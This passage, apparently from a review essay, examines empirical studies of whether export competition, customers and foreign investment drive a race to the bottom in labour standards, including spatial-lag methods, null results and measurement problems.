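These estimates give a rough way to predict the effect of a change in customers. If a country moved 46 per cent of its exports, the share Zambia sends to China, from buyers that score 25 for practices to one that scores 15, its customers' average score would fall by 4.6 points. Its own score would eventually fall by about 1.5 points, equivalent to the annual reports recording one new type of violation, such as dismissal for union activity. Moving 10 per cent instead would lower its score by about 0.3 points.

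The trade shares behind these figures date from around 2009. China and its labour law have changed since then, notably with the Labour Contract Law of 2008. A prediction for today would need each country's current export shares, a current score for China on a comparable scale, and some idea of where the goods would otherwise have gone. The threshold that Cao and colleagues found for other human rights would make the prediction harder still, because a country's loss would depend on how close it already was to that threshold.

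The type of goods probably also matters. Greenhill and colleagues suspect that customer pressure is strongest for branded products, since consumers can boycott a shoe company more easily than a copper mine. Most of what Africa sold to China around 2010 was metal, oil and other raw materials. If European buyers of Zambian copper never put much pressure on the mines, replacing them with Chinese buyers would make little difference. The simulation would then overstate the decline in Zambia, and a shift in clothing exports towards lax markets would be more worrying than the same shift in copper.

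Rich countries could cause such a shift themselves. Adolph and colleagues argue that if the European Union put a tariff on a poor country's goods and its exporters sold them to China instead, the country would lose some of the pressure that had supported its labour standards, even if the tariff's supporters meant to help its workers.

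## The case that export competition has caused no race

A California effect would not rule out a race among exporters, because a country's competitors could push its standards down while its customers push them up. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi looked for such a race in samples of 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and 144 countries from 1994 to 2010, and found no evidence of it. They accept that union rights deteriorated in many countries as trade grew, and that earlier researchers found governments' labour practices moving together. But they consider it premature to call this a race, because the results depend on how researchers measure competition.

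### Five choices in measuring competition

In a race to the bottom, governments lower their standards when their competitors do, but the usual spatial lag also includes years in which competitors improved. Suppose a country's competitors gain a point in half of all years and lose a point in the other half. The country gains half a point whenever they improve and does not change when they decline. A regression on all the years would give a ρ of 0.25, which could be mistaken for a race even though the country's standards never fall. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi therefore keep only the cases in which the competitors' combined score fell from one year to the next.

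They also define competitors by their exports, using a finer product classification than Wang's. One of Wang's ten categories contains both wood products and steel, so a plywood exporter and a steel exporter would count as close rivals. The next level of the classification separates them. Even finer levels would describe competition more exactly, but many countries, especially poorer ones, have missing or inconsistent data at those levels.

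The study measures the similarity of two countries by the correlation between their exports across these product groups. If one country exports 70 per cent clothing, 20 per cent shoes and 10 per cent steel, and another exports 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the correlation is 0.97. If the other country's exports are instead 10 per cent clothing, 10 per cent shoes and 80 per cent steel, the correlation is −0.63. The study counts negative correlations as zero, reasoning that countries with dissimilar exports don't compete.

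Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi multiply similarity by the competitor's average share of world exports in the products both countries sell, because similarity alone would give Cambodia the same weight for China as China has for Cambodia. If the similarity is 0.9, and China supplies 30 per cent of these exports and Cambodia 2 per cent, China's weight for Cambodia is 0.27 and Cambodia's weight for China is 0.018.

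The fourth choice is how to treat countries that face more competition than others. Most researchers scale each country's weights to add up to one, so a country's only competitor gets a weight of 1 whether their similarity is 0.1 or 0.9. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi instead divide every weight in the sample by the same number, which preserves the differences in how much competition countries face.

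As a result, the lag is a weighted sum that can change even when no competitor's labour practices do. A competitor that scores 10 and has a weight of 0.1 adds 1 to the sum. If it wins market share and its weight doubles, it adds 2. It would add the same amount if its weight stayed at 0.1 and its score rose to 20. The equation thus treats growing pressure from a low-standard competitor as an improvement in that competitor's standards. Some of the cases the study keeps as declines may also be years in which competitors lost market share. A check with weights that add up to one avoids most of this problem.

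Finally, a country's labour standards can affect its competitors' standards as well as be affected by them. To address this, the study uses competitors' scores from the previous year, with the ideology and level of democracy of their governments as instruments. If a pro-business party wins power in a rival country and union rights there deteriorate, the analysis uses only the part of the deterioration that the change in politics predicts.

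### The estimates

The equation also includes country effects, an effect for each five-year period, and controls such as income, democracy and foreign investment. It covers labour practices but not laws, because Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi think worries about competitiveness ultimately concern practices. The table shows the coefficient on competitors' practices, which would be positive if there were a race. The figure in brackets is the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary by chance. An estimate usually has to be at least about twice its standard error to be statistically significant.

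| Data | Country-years | Controlling for the country's own score a year earlier | Without that control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosley and Uno, 137 countries, 1985–2002 | 884 | 0.004 (0.025) | 0.001 (0.026) |
| WorkR, 144 countries, 1994–2010 | 765 | −0.025 (0.060) | −0.049 (0.094) |

None of the four estimates is close to statistically significant. The estimate of 0.004 is about a sixth of its standard error, and both WorkR estimates have the opposite sign from the one a race would produce. These estimates aren't comparable with Davies and Vadlamannati's 0.41 because the weights here don't add up to one. Whether they are precise enough to rule out a modest race is a separate question.

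The instruments pass the usual tests. One test measures how well they predict competitors' scores, with 10 as a common minimum, and gives 198 for Mosley and Uno's data and 44 for WorkR. Another tests whether the instruments are consistent with each other, and gives p-values between 0.33 and 0.83. Olney's instruments narrowly failed this second test for sales back to the United States. The second test could miss a problem that affects both instruments, such as a political shift across a whole region.

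If the negative WorkR estimates reflected a real effect, countries would be improving their practices as their competitors' practices worsened. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi suggest that some governments might respond to a low-cost rival by moving to better products and working conditions. This resembles the case in Chau and Kanbur's model in which standards are strategic substitutes. But the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish such a response from no response.

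Few of the controls are significant either. In Mosley and Uno's data, countries with an International Monetary Fund agreement had slightly better practices the following year. In WorkR, countries that had ratified the ILO convention on freedom of association scored about a quarter of a grade lower, which fits Davies and Vadlamannati's finding that ratification is associated with worse practices.

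### Chill and other checks

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi tested for regulatory chill by looking at whether governments improve their practices after their main competitors have improved theirs. They found no sign that governments do.

The test would miss some kinds of regulatory chill. A government might be willing to raise its standards only if all its main rivals did too, as with the white phosphorus ban at Berne, so a small improvement in its competitors' combined score would not change its decision.

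They also repeated the main analysis with many of its features changed, one or a few at a time.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Include the years in which competitors improved | Not significant |
| Ignore export volumes | Positive, not significant |
| Make each country's weights add up to one | Not significant with WorkR; negative and significant with Mosley and Uno's data |
| Use a finer product classification | No evidence of a race |
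| Use only the ten broadest product categories | Positive in one WorkR model (p < 0.10); otherwise no evidence of a race |
| Use no instruments | No evidence of a race |
| Use earlier values of the spatial lag as instruments | Positive, not significant |
| Replace the five-year effects with a time trend | No evidence of a race |
| Control for customers' labour practices | No evidence of a race |
| Include only low- and middle-income countries, or exclude democracies | Not significant |

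The one positive result is the weakest in the table. Its model leaves out the country's own score a year earlier and doesn't allow for errors that persist from one year to the next, which can make a chance pattern look significant. With this many checks, one result significant at the 10 per cent level is unsurprising. The model also uses the same ten product categories as Wang's measure, and categories this broad can pair countries that are alike in other ways, such as income or region, and whose labour practices would move together even without competition.

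The negative result with weights that add up to one is harder to explain because, taken literally, it means that standards rise when competitors' standards fall. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi distrust it because scaling the weights this way ignores differences in countries' exposure to trade competition. In a formal test, these differences significantly affected the results for 1985 to 2002 but not for 1994 to 2010, perhaps because more countries were trading heavily in the later period.

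Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi find no race among poor exporters, where Chan and Ross expected one, or among autocracies, which might be freer to repress unions. Country effects probably matter as well, since Wang left them out and a standard test favoured including them in Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's regressions. But even their simplest regressions, which lack country effects, show no significant response to competitors' practices, so the positive findings of earlier studies can't be due only to missing country effects.

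### What the study doesn't cover

The study is about competition for export markets, but a government may worry more about imports that undercut firms in its home market, or about losing foreign investment. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi include FDI only as a control and don't test whether a country's labour standards follow those of its rivals for investment, which is the competition Davies and Vadlamannati had in mind. Countries could therefore, in principle, be racing to the bottom for factories but not for export orders, though the two kinds of competition overlap because many foreign-owned factories produce for export.

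The study also covers only union rights, not wages, hours or safety. This is a serious gap if governments under pressure cut the standards that cost firms most, as Janz and Messerschmidt's results for 75 developing countries between 1982 and 2010 suggest. And a national score doesn't show what happens among suppliers. Factories that make shirts for the same brand might undercut each other on overtime pay while their governments' treatment of unions stays the same.

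Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi don't know why they found no race. A government's response may depend on details of domestic politics that broad measures of ideology and democracy don't capture. Or some governments may respond by cutting standards and others by upgrading, which a single coefficient for all countries would hide.

### Does more foreign investment weaken union rights?

Im and McLaren directly tested whether a country's union rights weaken when it gains better access to global capital, or when more countries compete with it for investment. In their model, cheaper offshoring leaves bargaining rights unchanged, but those rights fall towards zero when a very large number of host countries compete for investment.

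The figures below are from Im and McLaren's September 2021 draft, in which they call the empirical work preliminary. The abstract of their 2023 working paper reports the same overall conclusion, and the *Journal of Development Economics* published the article in 2026.

They use Mosley and Uno's combined score for 1985 to 2002, covering 167 to 184 countries depending on the test. A simple chart of the changes between 1990 and 2000 shows that foreign investment rose and union rights weakened in most countries, which explains why many people believe in a race. But rights did not weaken most in the countries where investment rose most.

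They measure access to global capital by the stock of inward FDI as a share of GDP. This share averages 38 per cent, but reaches nearly 2,400 per cent in one case, presumably a small financial centre. A few such cases could dominate an ordinary regression.

Reverse causation is a problem here too. Im and McLaren give the example of a pro-business party that restricts unions and cuts corporate taxes. If the tax cuts raise investment, it would look as if the investment had weakened union rights.

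Their instrument predicts a country's FDI from decisions investors make about other countries. Suppose 80 per cent of the foreign investment in a country is American and 20 per cent is Japanese at the start of the period. American investment in the rest of the world then doubles from 100 to 200, while Japanese investment grows from 100 to 110. The predicted figure rises from 100 to 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 110 = 182. A country whose investors were mostly Japanese would have a much smaller predicted rise. The calculation uses nothing the host government does after the start of the period, so a new tax law or a crackdown on unions can't affect the prediction.

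The regressions include country and year effects. The only other controls allow countries that began the period richer, or were leaving communism, to follow their own paths over time. Controlling for each year's growth or democracy score could have biased the estimates, since foreign investment may affect those too.

In the ordinary regression, an extra percentage point of FDI is associated with a labour score 0.001 points lower, with a standard error of 0.001. The estimate with the instrument is −0.332, with a standard error of 0.875. Neither estimate is statistically significant.

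The second estimate carries almost no information. The test of how well the instrument predicts FDI gives 0.16, and researchers usually want at least 10. For a rise in FDI of about 23 percentage points, which is the gap between countries at the 25th and 75th percentiles, the margin of error is about 39 points of labour score in either direction, more than the whole scale. Im and McLaren also tried instruments based on natural disasters and civil violence in neighbouring countries, and on changes in the economic distance between trading partners, but all were too weak to use.

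Comparing countries this way could also hide part of a race. In the earlier example of a coup, one country lost about 1.3 points and its rival lost about 0.7 by reacting, so comparing the two would show a loss of only about 0.7. If governments follow each other, countries that received little new investment would also have cut their standards, and the regression would understate the effect. Year effects would also remove any decline shared equally by all countries.

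### Nearby and distant competitors

The instrument works much better when the regression also lets the effect of FDI vary with the distance to a country's competitors. For each source of a country's investment, such as the United States, Im and McLaren calculate the average distance from the country to the other places where that source invests, giving more weight to places that receive more. They then average across the country's sources. The median is roughly 7,400 kilometres.

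They expected FDI to be more likely to weaken union rights where competitors were close, but found that it goes with stronger rights in countries whose competitors are nearby and weaker rights in countries whose competitors are far away. The estimates imply that the effect turns from positive to negative at roughly 10,000 kilometres. For a country at the median, it is small, positive and not statistically significant.

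Im and McLaren describe all these effects as relatively small. That description is fair for countries with distant competitors, where a rise of 23 percentage points in FDI lowers the labour score by 1.3 to 2.5 points, equivalent to one or two new types of violation in the annual reports. But where competitors are closest, the same rise in FDI raises the score by 6 to 7.5 points, a fifth of the scale. If this is right, the average effect is near zero partly because large gains in some countries offset losses in others.

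The pattern may have a simpler explanation. Most foreign investment goes to rich countries, so a country whose competitors are "nearby" is often just one close to Western Europe or North America. Such countries might have improved their labour rights in these years to join the European Union or to satisfy strict customers, while also attracting investment. The separate time paths for post-communist countries partly address this problem, but they do not cover other countries on the edge of the rich world.

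Geographic distance is also a poor proxy for similarity. In Im and McLaren's companion paper on working conditions, competition is most damaging when countries do the same work. Im and McLaren therefore built a second measure from the shares of seven industries in each country's GDP. This measure treats manufacturing as a single industry, so it doesn't distinguish a country that sews shirts from one that builds cars. The instrument is useless here, with a test result of 0.075. The ordinary regression gives a weak result, in the same unexpected direction as the result for geographic distance.

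### Counting the competitors

To test whether competing with more countries for foreign investment weakens a country's union rights, Im and McLaren count the other countries that receive investment from the same source countries. If German and Japanese companies invest in Thailand, for example, Thailand's competitors are the other countries where German or Japanese companies invest. Im and McLaren adjust the count for competitors that receive investment from more than one of these sources. The count averages 104 and ranges from 5 to 227.

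Each additional competitor is associated with a labour score 0.008 points lower (standard error 0.008), which is not statistically significant. Even 50 more competitors would lower the score by only 0.4 points. When the effect is allowed to vary with distance, more competitors are associated with weaker rights where those competitors are far away, but the effect is barely significant.

These estimates do not use an instrument, so they are correlations after adjusting for country and year effects. A country's count also rises when it attracts a new investor that operates worldwide, such as the United States, so it could go up because the country has become more attractive, even if the country faces no more competition. The model's prediction is about similar hosts, so a count that weights all hosts equally is a loose test of it.

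### Newer data

Neither study seems to have a published replication, and neither covers any year after 2010. The decline in labour rights has probably continued since then. Miravet and Martinez (2026) cite United Nations figures that show compliance with labour rights falling worldwide between 2015 and 2023 while trade grew considerably. The same broad correlation made a race look plausible in the 1990s, but it can't show whether governments were responding to each other.

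Yujeong Yang's talk *Racing to the Bottom* described a more recent dataset, covering 109 countries from 2005 to 2018, for studying how Chinese investment affects collective labour rights in the countries that receive it. Investment from developed democracies may improve those rights, and Yang examines whether investment from a country with weak rights does the same. This is closer to the question behind the Shanghai effect than to whether host countries undercut each other.

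CIRIGHTS now runs to 2022, so researchers could repeat Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's analysis with another twelve years of data. But CIRIGHTS has only three grades for each right, which makes it even coarser than WorkR.

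## Why studies of the same question disagree

Davies and Vadlamannati found a race to the bottom in Mosley and Uno's scores for 1985 to 2002, but Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi found none using practices scores from the same index and years. The data can't explain the difference, much of which comes from how each pair separated competition from everything else that was changing and from the kind of competition they had in mind.

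### When every country falls at once

Suppose three countries score 10, 20 and 30 for labour rights, and each government ignores the others. A world recession then lowers every score by the same amount.

| Year | Country A | Country B | Country C | Average of A's competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| 2 | 9 | 19 | 29 | 24 |
| 3 | 6 | 16 | 26 | 21 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 20 |
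| 5 | 5 | 15 | 25 | 20 |

The straight line that best fits A's scores falls by 1.4 points a year. A is above that line in years 1, 2 and 5 and below it in years 3 and 4. Its competitors' average is above and below the line in the same years and by the same amounts. A regression with country effects and a straight-line trend would therefore estimate ρ as 1, as if each government had matched its competitors point for point. This happens only because the scores fall unevenly. If they had fallen by the same amount every year, the trend would have absorbed the whole decline.

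Davies and Vadlamannati use such a trend and also control for each country's own score the year before. If scores everywhere drift down together, a country that scored a point lower last year, and whose competitors score a point lower this year, should score about a point lower itself. The coefficients on its past score and its competitors' scores should then add up to about 1, even if no government reacts to another. With the GDP weights, they add up to 0.96 for practices, 0.93 for laws and 1.16 for the combined score.

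This could also explain why Davies and Vadlamannati's ρ is larger for practices than for laws. Scores for practices carry over less from one year to the next (0.59, against 0.80 for laws). A gradual decline shared by all countries would therefore produce a ρ of about 0.41 for practices and 0.20 for laws. The estimates are 0.37 and 0.13.

Real competition could produce the same figures. When Davies and Vadlamannati weight by GDP per person, the coefficients add up to about 1.7, which is harder to explain by a shared decline. A shared decline might still explain it if rich countries' scores fell less than others', because matching the same decline would then take a larger coefficient. But Davies and Vadlamannati's preferred estimates, which weight by GDP, are close to what one would expect without a race.

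### Comparing countries within the same year

Adding year effects can remedy this by making the regression compare countries only with each other in the same year, but it creates the opposite error.

In year 1 of the example, the three countries score 10, 20 and 30, and their competitors average 25, 20 and 15 respectively. A country's own score is 10 points higher for every 5 points its competitors' average is lower, so the slope is −2.

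The slope is negative only because each average leaves out the country's own score, as in Olney's estimates with equal weights. It is not evidence of how governments behave. If they had copied each other until their scores were 14, 20 and 26, the competitors' averages would be 23, 20 and 17, and the slope would still be −2. With equal weights and n countries, the slope is always −(n − 1), so for Olney's 26 OECD members it would be −25.

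When Davies and Vadlamannati replaced their trend with year effects, ρ fell from 0.41 to −5.8 for the combined score. With year effects, it was −8.2 for practices and −4.9 for laws. Taken literally, a ρ of −5.8 means that when competitors cut their standards by one point, a government raises its own by almost six.

Weighting by GDP makes the arithmetic less tidy than in the example, but the problem remains. A country with 0.1 per cent of the sample's GDP has almost the same competitors as every other small country. If it scores 10 points below the sample average, its competitors' average is only 0.01 points above the sample average. For a country with 20 per cent of the GDP and the same score, the difference is 2.5 points. The estimate with year effects therefore depends heavily on a few large economies.

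Davies and Vadlamannati give another reason for avoiding year effects. If countries are very similar, competition should lead them to similar standards, so there would be almost no variation to compare within one year even if the race were real. They are right, and the −5.8 is not evidence against a race. But the 0.41 could still reflect an uneven decline that all countries shared.

A better solution is to use weights that give countries different competitors. A researcher can then ask whether, in the same year, standards fell more in clothing exporters whose rivals had cut theirs than in copper exporters whose rivals had not. A recession that hits every country does not distort the comparison. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi use export weights that allow this comparison, but they include an effect for each five-year period instead of each year because they also worry that annual effects produce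 false negatives.

Five-year effects don't remove any movement that countries share within each period. That movement would push the estimates towards finding a race, so it can't explain why Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi found none. The arithmetic that pulls estimates down should be weaker with their weights, but it may help explain why they got a significantly negative result for 1985 to 2002 when they made each country's weights add up to one.

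### Different rivals and different questions

Davies and Vadlamannati studied competition for foreign investment, while Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi studied competition for export markets. A country may have different rivals for shirt orders than for a car plant, so both studies could be right.

Researchers have defined competitors in several other ways. Some earlier studies, including Mosley and Uno's, counted countries in the same tenth of the world income ranking. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013) also tried weighting countries by population, by distance and by closeness to large markets. These definitions give the same country quite different competitors, and there is no reason to expect its government to respond to all of them equally.

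Results for FDI similarly vary with the type of investment. *Unravelling the 'race to the bottom' argument* (Messerschmidt and Janz, 2020) cites research from 2012 in which manufacturing investment is associated with better labour rights and services investment with worse ones. It also cites a 2019 study in which joint ventures and newly built facilities are associated with better rights, while mergers and acquisitions make no significant difference. A country's total FDI combines all of these types, so its average effect depends on which types the countries in the sample received.

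Messerschmidt and Janz divide labour rights, rather than investment, into types. They find that collective rights improved while costlier standards weakened, but the evidence for the improvement is stronger. Larger FDI stocks and larger yearly inflows are both associated with stronger collective rights. Only larger inflows are associated with weaker rules on contracts, hours and dismissal, and that effect is smaller.

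One argument is that workers who are allowed to strike may never do so, whereas overtime pay costs employers money immediately. If so, a study of union rights and a study of overtime rules could cover the same countries and years and reach opposite conclusions, both correct.

Literature reviews sometimes blur these differences. Messerschmidt and Janz list Greenhill and colleagues among the studies that link FDI to better standards, although Greenhill and colleagues found no such link. Im and McLaren state that Olney used Mosley and Uno's index, but he used the OECD's index of dismissal rules. Simply counting the studies for and against a race to the bottom is therefore a poor way to judge the evidence.

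Im and McLaren's null result is compatible with Davies and Vadlamannati's positive one for a different reason. Im and McLaren's result concerns whether governments' reactions to other countries' standards shift, while Davies and Vadlamannati's concerns the slope of those reactions, meaning how much one country's standards change when others' do.

Governments might also respond in opposite directions. Guasti (2020), in *The systemic effects of labour rights promotion*, found that labour clauses in trade agreements with the United States can lead to more labour abuses among the signatories' competitors. Standards in those countries worsen because standards elsewhere are improving, the opposite of what a positive ρ would mean. This may happen because orders move from factories under scrutiny to factories that aren't, which then meet the new demand with longer hours.

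Guasti found another mixed response in Brazil, where competition from Chinese goods can increase the number of children working in the states it hits. But competing states diversified, which lowered the total number of children at work. An estimate of the average response would hide such differences.

### How large a race could the null results miss?

A statistically insignificant result may mean that there is no effect, or only that the study couldn't measure the effect precisely. The range of values compatible with the estimate, commonly taken as the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors, helps to tell these apart.

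The size of a coefficient on a spatial lag also depends on the scale of the weights. Suppose a country has two competitors, with weights of 0.3 and 0.1. Both competitors lose one point, and the country loses 0.2 points in response. The coefficient is 0.5 with these weights, but 0.2 if the weights are rescaled to sum to one.

| Scale of the weights | Weights | Fall in the spatial lag | Coefficient |
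|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled to add up to one | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Left as they are | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| All divided by four | 0.075 and 0.025 | 0.1 | 2 |

The government behaves the same way in every row. Davies and Vadlamannati use the first kind of scale, while Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi use something like the third. Comparing Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's coefficients of 0.004 and −0.025 with Davies and Vadlamannati's 0.41 therefore doesn't show that the race is a hundred times weaker than Davies and Vadlamannati thought, or that it goes in the opposite direction.

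Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's estimate from the WorkR data is −0.025 with a standard error of 0.060, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.14 to 0.09. Under their scaling, the weights on competitors add up to at most one for the country with the most competition, and to less for other countries. The top of the interval therefore roughly implies that if all of a country's competitors lost a full grade, the country would lose at most about 0.09 of a grade the next year.

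About 73 per cent of a country's score carries over each year, so the loss could build up to roughly a third of a grade if the competitors stayed at their lower level. Calculated the same way, Davies and Vadlamannati's estimate for practices implies that a country would eventually lose nine tenths of what its competitors lost. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's result therefore rules out a race that strong in export competition between 1994 and 2010, but not one about a third as strong.

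The range for Mosley and Uno's data is narrower, about −0.05 to 0.05, but harder to convert because the article is unclear about the scores' units.

Some of the imprecision comes from using a better test, which leaves fewer observations. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi used two datasets, one covering 137 countries over 18 years and the other 144 countries over 17, each with roughly 2,450 country-years. They kept only the cases in which competitors' standards had fallen, which left 884 country-years in one dataset and 765 in the other.

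They also relate a country's practices to its competitors' practices in the previous year, whereas Davies and Vadlamannati relate them within the same year. If governments react within months, the previous year's scores would capture only part of the response.

Im and McLaren's estimates vary greatly in precision. In their ordinary regression, a rise in FDI of 23 percentage points of GDP would lower the labour score by at most about 0.07 points. This would be strong evidence against a race to the bottom if it were reliable, but the regression doesn't account for reverse causation. The version with an instrument does, but its margin of error is wider than the labour score's entire scale.

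Their estimate for the number of competing host countries lies between these extremes. It is compatible with anything from a fall of about 1.2 points to a rise of 0.4 when a country gains 50 more competitors. The study is therefore consistent with a modest race to the bottom as more countries open up to investment, but not with a collapse in union rights.

### Did rights get worse, or did the reports get better?

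Labour standards scores are based on written reports, so they can fall because standards got worse or because the people writing the reports found more violations. Most of these studies assume the recorded fall is real and disagree about its cause.

Researchers have had this argument about other human rights. In 2014 the political scientist Christopher Fariss argued that reports on torture and political killing had become more demanding over time, so flat scores hid a real improvement. He combined the scores with records of mass killings and executions, which he assumed were consistent from year to year, and allowed for changes in the standard behind the other scores. The combined measure showed that governments' respect for these rights had improved.

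Cingranelli, of CIRIGHTS, and Mikhail Filippov replied in 2018 that the improvement depended on this assumption, which gave great weight to rare events such as genocide and little to common abuses such as torture. The same upward trend appeared when they replaced the scores for common abuses with random numbers, but it disappeared when they treated all the indicators similarly.

The same doubt applies to labour scores. After controlling for factors such as income and democracy, Davies and Vadlamannati estimate that the combined score fell by 0.47 points a year, or about 8 points between 1985 and 2002. If the top score of 37 means no recorded violations, the average country was about 11 points below it over the period, which suggests a gap of roughly 7 points at the start and 15 at the end. If rights had not changed, the reports would have had to record about twice as large a share of violations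 in 2002 as in 1985 to produce this fall.

This would require better reporting to have had a large effect, which isn't absurd. Monitors probably found it easier to gather information after the Cold War, when many countries gained a freer press and independent unions. Better reporting doesn't have to explain the whole fall, and it could easily account for a third or half of it.

Davies and Vadlamannati's results are weak evidence that the scores reflect more than reporting. They expect reports to cover factories better than farms, which should give industrial countries worse scores. Instead, they estimate that industrial countries score slightly better, by about 0.3 points for every additional 10 percentage points of GDP from industry. But industrial countries may treat unions better by enough to hide the difference in reporting. The evidence also concerns differences between countries more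 than changes over time.

In Latin America, however, governments in the 1980s and 1990s mostly loosened the laws on working conditions and were far less likely to weaken collective rights, according to the political scientist Murillo, whom Messerschmidt and Janz cite. Colombia, Guatemala and Panama even strengthened collective rights while loosening the rules on conditions. Yet Davies and Vadlamannati report a similar downward trend in every region on an index that covers only collective rights. That decline might reflect worse treatment in practice or more thorough reporting.

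For laws, researchers can avoid the problem by reading the laws themselves. Messerschmidt and Janz's scores come from a Cambridge University database that codes statutes, court decisions and binding collective agreements on 40 points, so a longer State Department report can't change them. Researchers have no equivalent source for practices. A count of murdered trade unionists might be fairly consistent over time, but murders are rare and concentrated in a few countries, so a corrected trend would depend on those murders in the way that Cingranelli and Filippov criticised.

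If part of the decline is an artefact, it affects the studies differently. Better reporting would inflate Davies and Vadlamannati's ρ, as would anything else that made scores fall unevenly across a shared group of countries. Im and McLaren's year effects remove any part of the fall that is the same in every country. Random errors in individual scores tend to push estimates towards zero, which could help to produce a null result if the instruments don't correct for them.

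### What data that end in 2002 or 2010 can say about today

Several of the main studies analyse the same 18 years of data from Mosley and Uno's index in different ways, so they aren't independent evidence. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's second dataset adds less new evidence than it seems to, because nine of its 17 years overlap with the first.

Mosley and Uno's series ends one year after China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, so it can't show how governments responded to the surge in Chinese exports that followed. The WorkR data cover that surge up to 2010 and show no race to the bottom either. They are therefore more relevant to present-day trade, even though their scores are cruder.

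Studies of different periods can also disagree because economic relationships change over time. *The Elusive Link Between FDI and Economic Growth*, by Bénétrix, Pallan and Panizza, re-examines the claim that FDI helps growth more in countries with a better-educated workforce or a more developed financial system. Studies with data from the 1970s and 1980s supported it, but the pattern largely disappears in more recent decades. Nobody has shown that the link between FDI and labour rights changed in the same way, but it would be risky to assume that it hasn't.

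The investment that governments compete for is changing as well. Collins and Doherty report in *The new investment race does not have to become a new development divide* that global FDI rose in 2025, but that the recovery is fragile and concentrated. A growing share goes to artificial intelligence infrastructure, semiconductors, critical minerals and clean technologies. Data centres employ few people once they are running, so union rights probably matter less to their owners than to clothing companies. Olney's results fit this, since American investment responded to dismissal rules mainly in labour-intensive industries.

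If so, governments trying to attract data centres and chip plants may have less reason to weaken unions, while governments of clothing exporters face much the same temptation to do so as in the 1990s. An estimate that averages over all countries and all investment from 1985 to 2002 would fit neither group well.

The old data are more useful for testing a general claim about globalisation. Trade and foreign investment grew very quickly in the 1990s, so if opening up to investment reliably led governments to weaken unions, the effect should be easiest to see then. Im and McLaren found that rights did not fall most where investment grew most. This is evidence against a strong and universal effect in that period, but we can learn little from it about the size of any effect now.

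### The studies side by side

In the table, a positive sign for competitors or customers means that a country's standards move in the same direction as theirs. A positive sign for FDI or trade means that standards are better where FDI or trade is higher.

| Study | Countries and years | Test | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosley and Uno | 90 developing, 1986–2002 | FDI and trade; no country effects | Positive for FDI, negative for trade |
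| Greenhill and colleagues | 90 developing, 1986–2002 | Customers' standards; random effects | Positive for laws, weak for practices |
| Davies and Vadlamannati (2011 draft) | 148, 1985–2002 | Competitors' standards, weighted by GDP; country effects and a trend | Positive, mainly for practices; negative with year effects |
| Olney | 26 OECD members, 1985–2007 | Competitors' dismissal rules; decade or five-year effects | Positive; negative or not significant with year effects |
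| Wang | 1994–2009 | Competitors' standards, weighted by similarity of exports; no country effects | Positive for practices, little for laws |
| Adolph and colleagues | 49 African, main test to 2002 | Customers' standards | Positive for practices, not significant for laws |
| Messerschmidt and Janz | 75 developing, 1982–2010 | FDI and five kinds of labour law | Positive for collective rights, negative for contracts, hours and dismissal (inflows only) |
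| Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi | 137, 1985–2002; 144, 1994–2010 | Competitors' practices, weighted by export competition; country and five-year effects | Not significant |
| Im and McLaren (2021 draft) | 167 to 184, 1985–2002 | FDI and number of competing hosts; country and year effects | Not significant on average |

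## Whether investors and buyers reward low standards

A government gains from cutting labour standards only if companies respond by bringing it more investment or more orders. Most of the studies so far examine whether governments follow each other, and assume that companies respond this way. Researchers who have tested this assumption find much clearer evidence that strict dismissal rules deter investors than that strong collective rights do. They also find that some buyers order more from factories with better conditions.

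### Investors and collective rights

In 1996 the economist Dani Rodrik published an influential study of where American companies invested in the 1980s. *International Trade and Core Labour Standards* (2000), a literature survey for the OECD, reports that he accounted for the host country's population, its income growth and the black-market premium on foreign currency, a sign of distorting government policies. He found that countries with stronger democratic rights attracted more American investment, and countries with worse child labour problems attracted less. The number of ILO conventions a country had ratified made no difference.

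This is evidence against the idea that investors seek out repression, but it is weak evidence about unions, because the democracy scores cover civil and political rights in general. Rodrik also controls for income growth but not income level, so the result for child labour could partly reflect American companies investing less in poor countries. *Core Labour Standards and FDI*, which follows countries over time, supports an explanation of this kind. It finds that child labour reduces FDI slightly overall, mainly because it slows economic development.

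In a study of 127 countries, *Core labour standards and foreign direct investment*, Kucera (2002) measured union rights more directly, using the list of violations that Mosley and Uno later adopted. Daude, Mazza and Morrison (2003), in *Core Labor Standards and Foreign Direct Investment in Latin America*, report that he found no solid evidence that investors prefer weak standards, and some signs that they prefer stable countries with strong ones. Im and McLaren describe his estimates for the rights to organise and bargain as statistically insignificant.

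Kucera compared countries at a single point in time, so a country's wealth or legal system could hide a penalty for strong union rights. He also tested each standard separately, which Daude and colleagues consider a serious weakness. If countries that respect unions also have little child labour, the estimate for union rights will include some of the effect of child labour. According to *Measuring Trade Union Rights Through Violations Recorded in Textual Sources*, scores built from his list can fail to separate countries that respect workers' rights from extremely repressive ones. Such errors would make any link with investment look weaker than it is.

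Other studies from this period used cruder methods. In 1996 the OECD ranked 74 countries on union rights and found a correlation of 0.20 between better rights and more FDI, but it didn't control for other factors. In 2002 Robert Flanagan found that ratifying ILO conventions had no influence on labour costs, exports or foreign investment.

Ratification of ILO conventions is a poor guide to how governments treat workers. Daude and colleagues point out that Belize, Haiti and the Dominican Republic had ratified both ILO conventions on forced labour when the US State Department put them in its worst category for forced labour. Brazil had not ratified the convention on freedom of association, because its law allowed only one union for each occupational group, but its unions were not necessarily weak. Investors who know this have no reason to care how many conventions a country has ratified.

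### Investors and dismissal rules

In *Industrial Relations Systems and US Foreign Direct Investment Abroad*, Cooke and Noble (1998) analysed several kinds of labour standard together, looking at American investment in nine industries across 33 rich and poor countries.

| Feature of the host country | American investment |
|---|---|
| More ILO conventions ratified | Higher |
| Policies that support works councils, which represent employees within a company | Higher |
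| Higher hourly labour costs | Higher |
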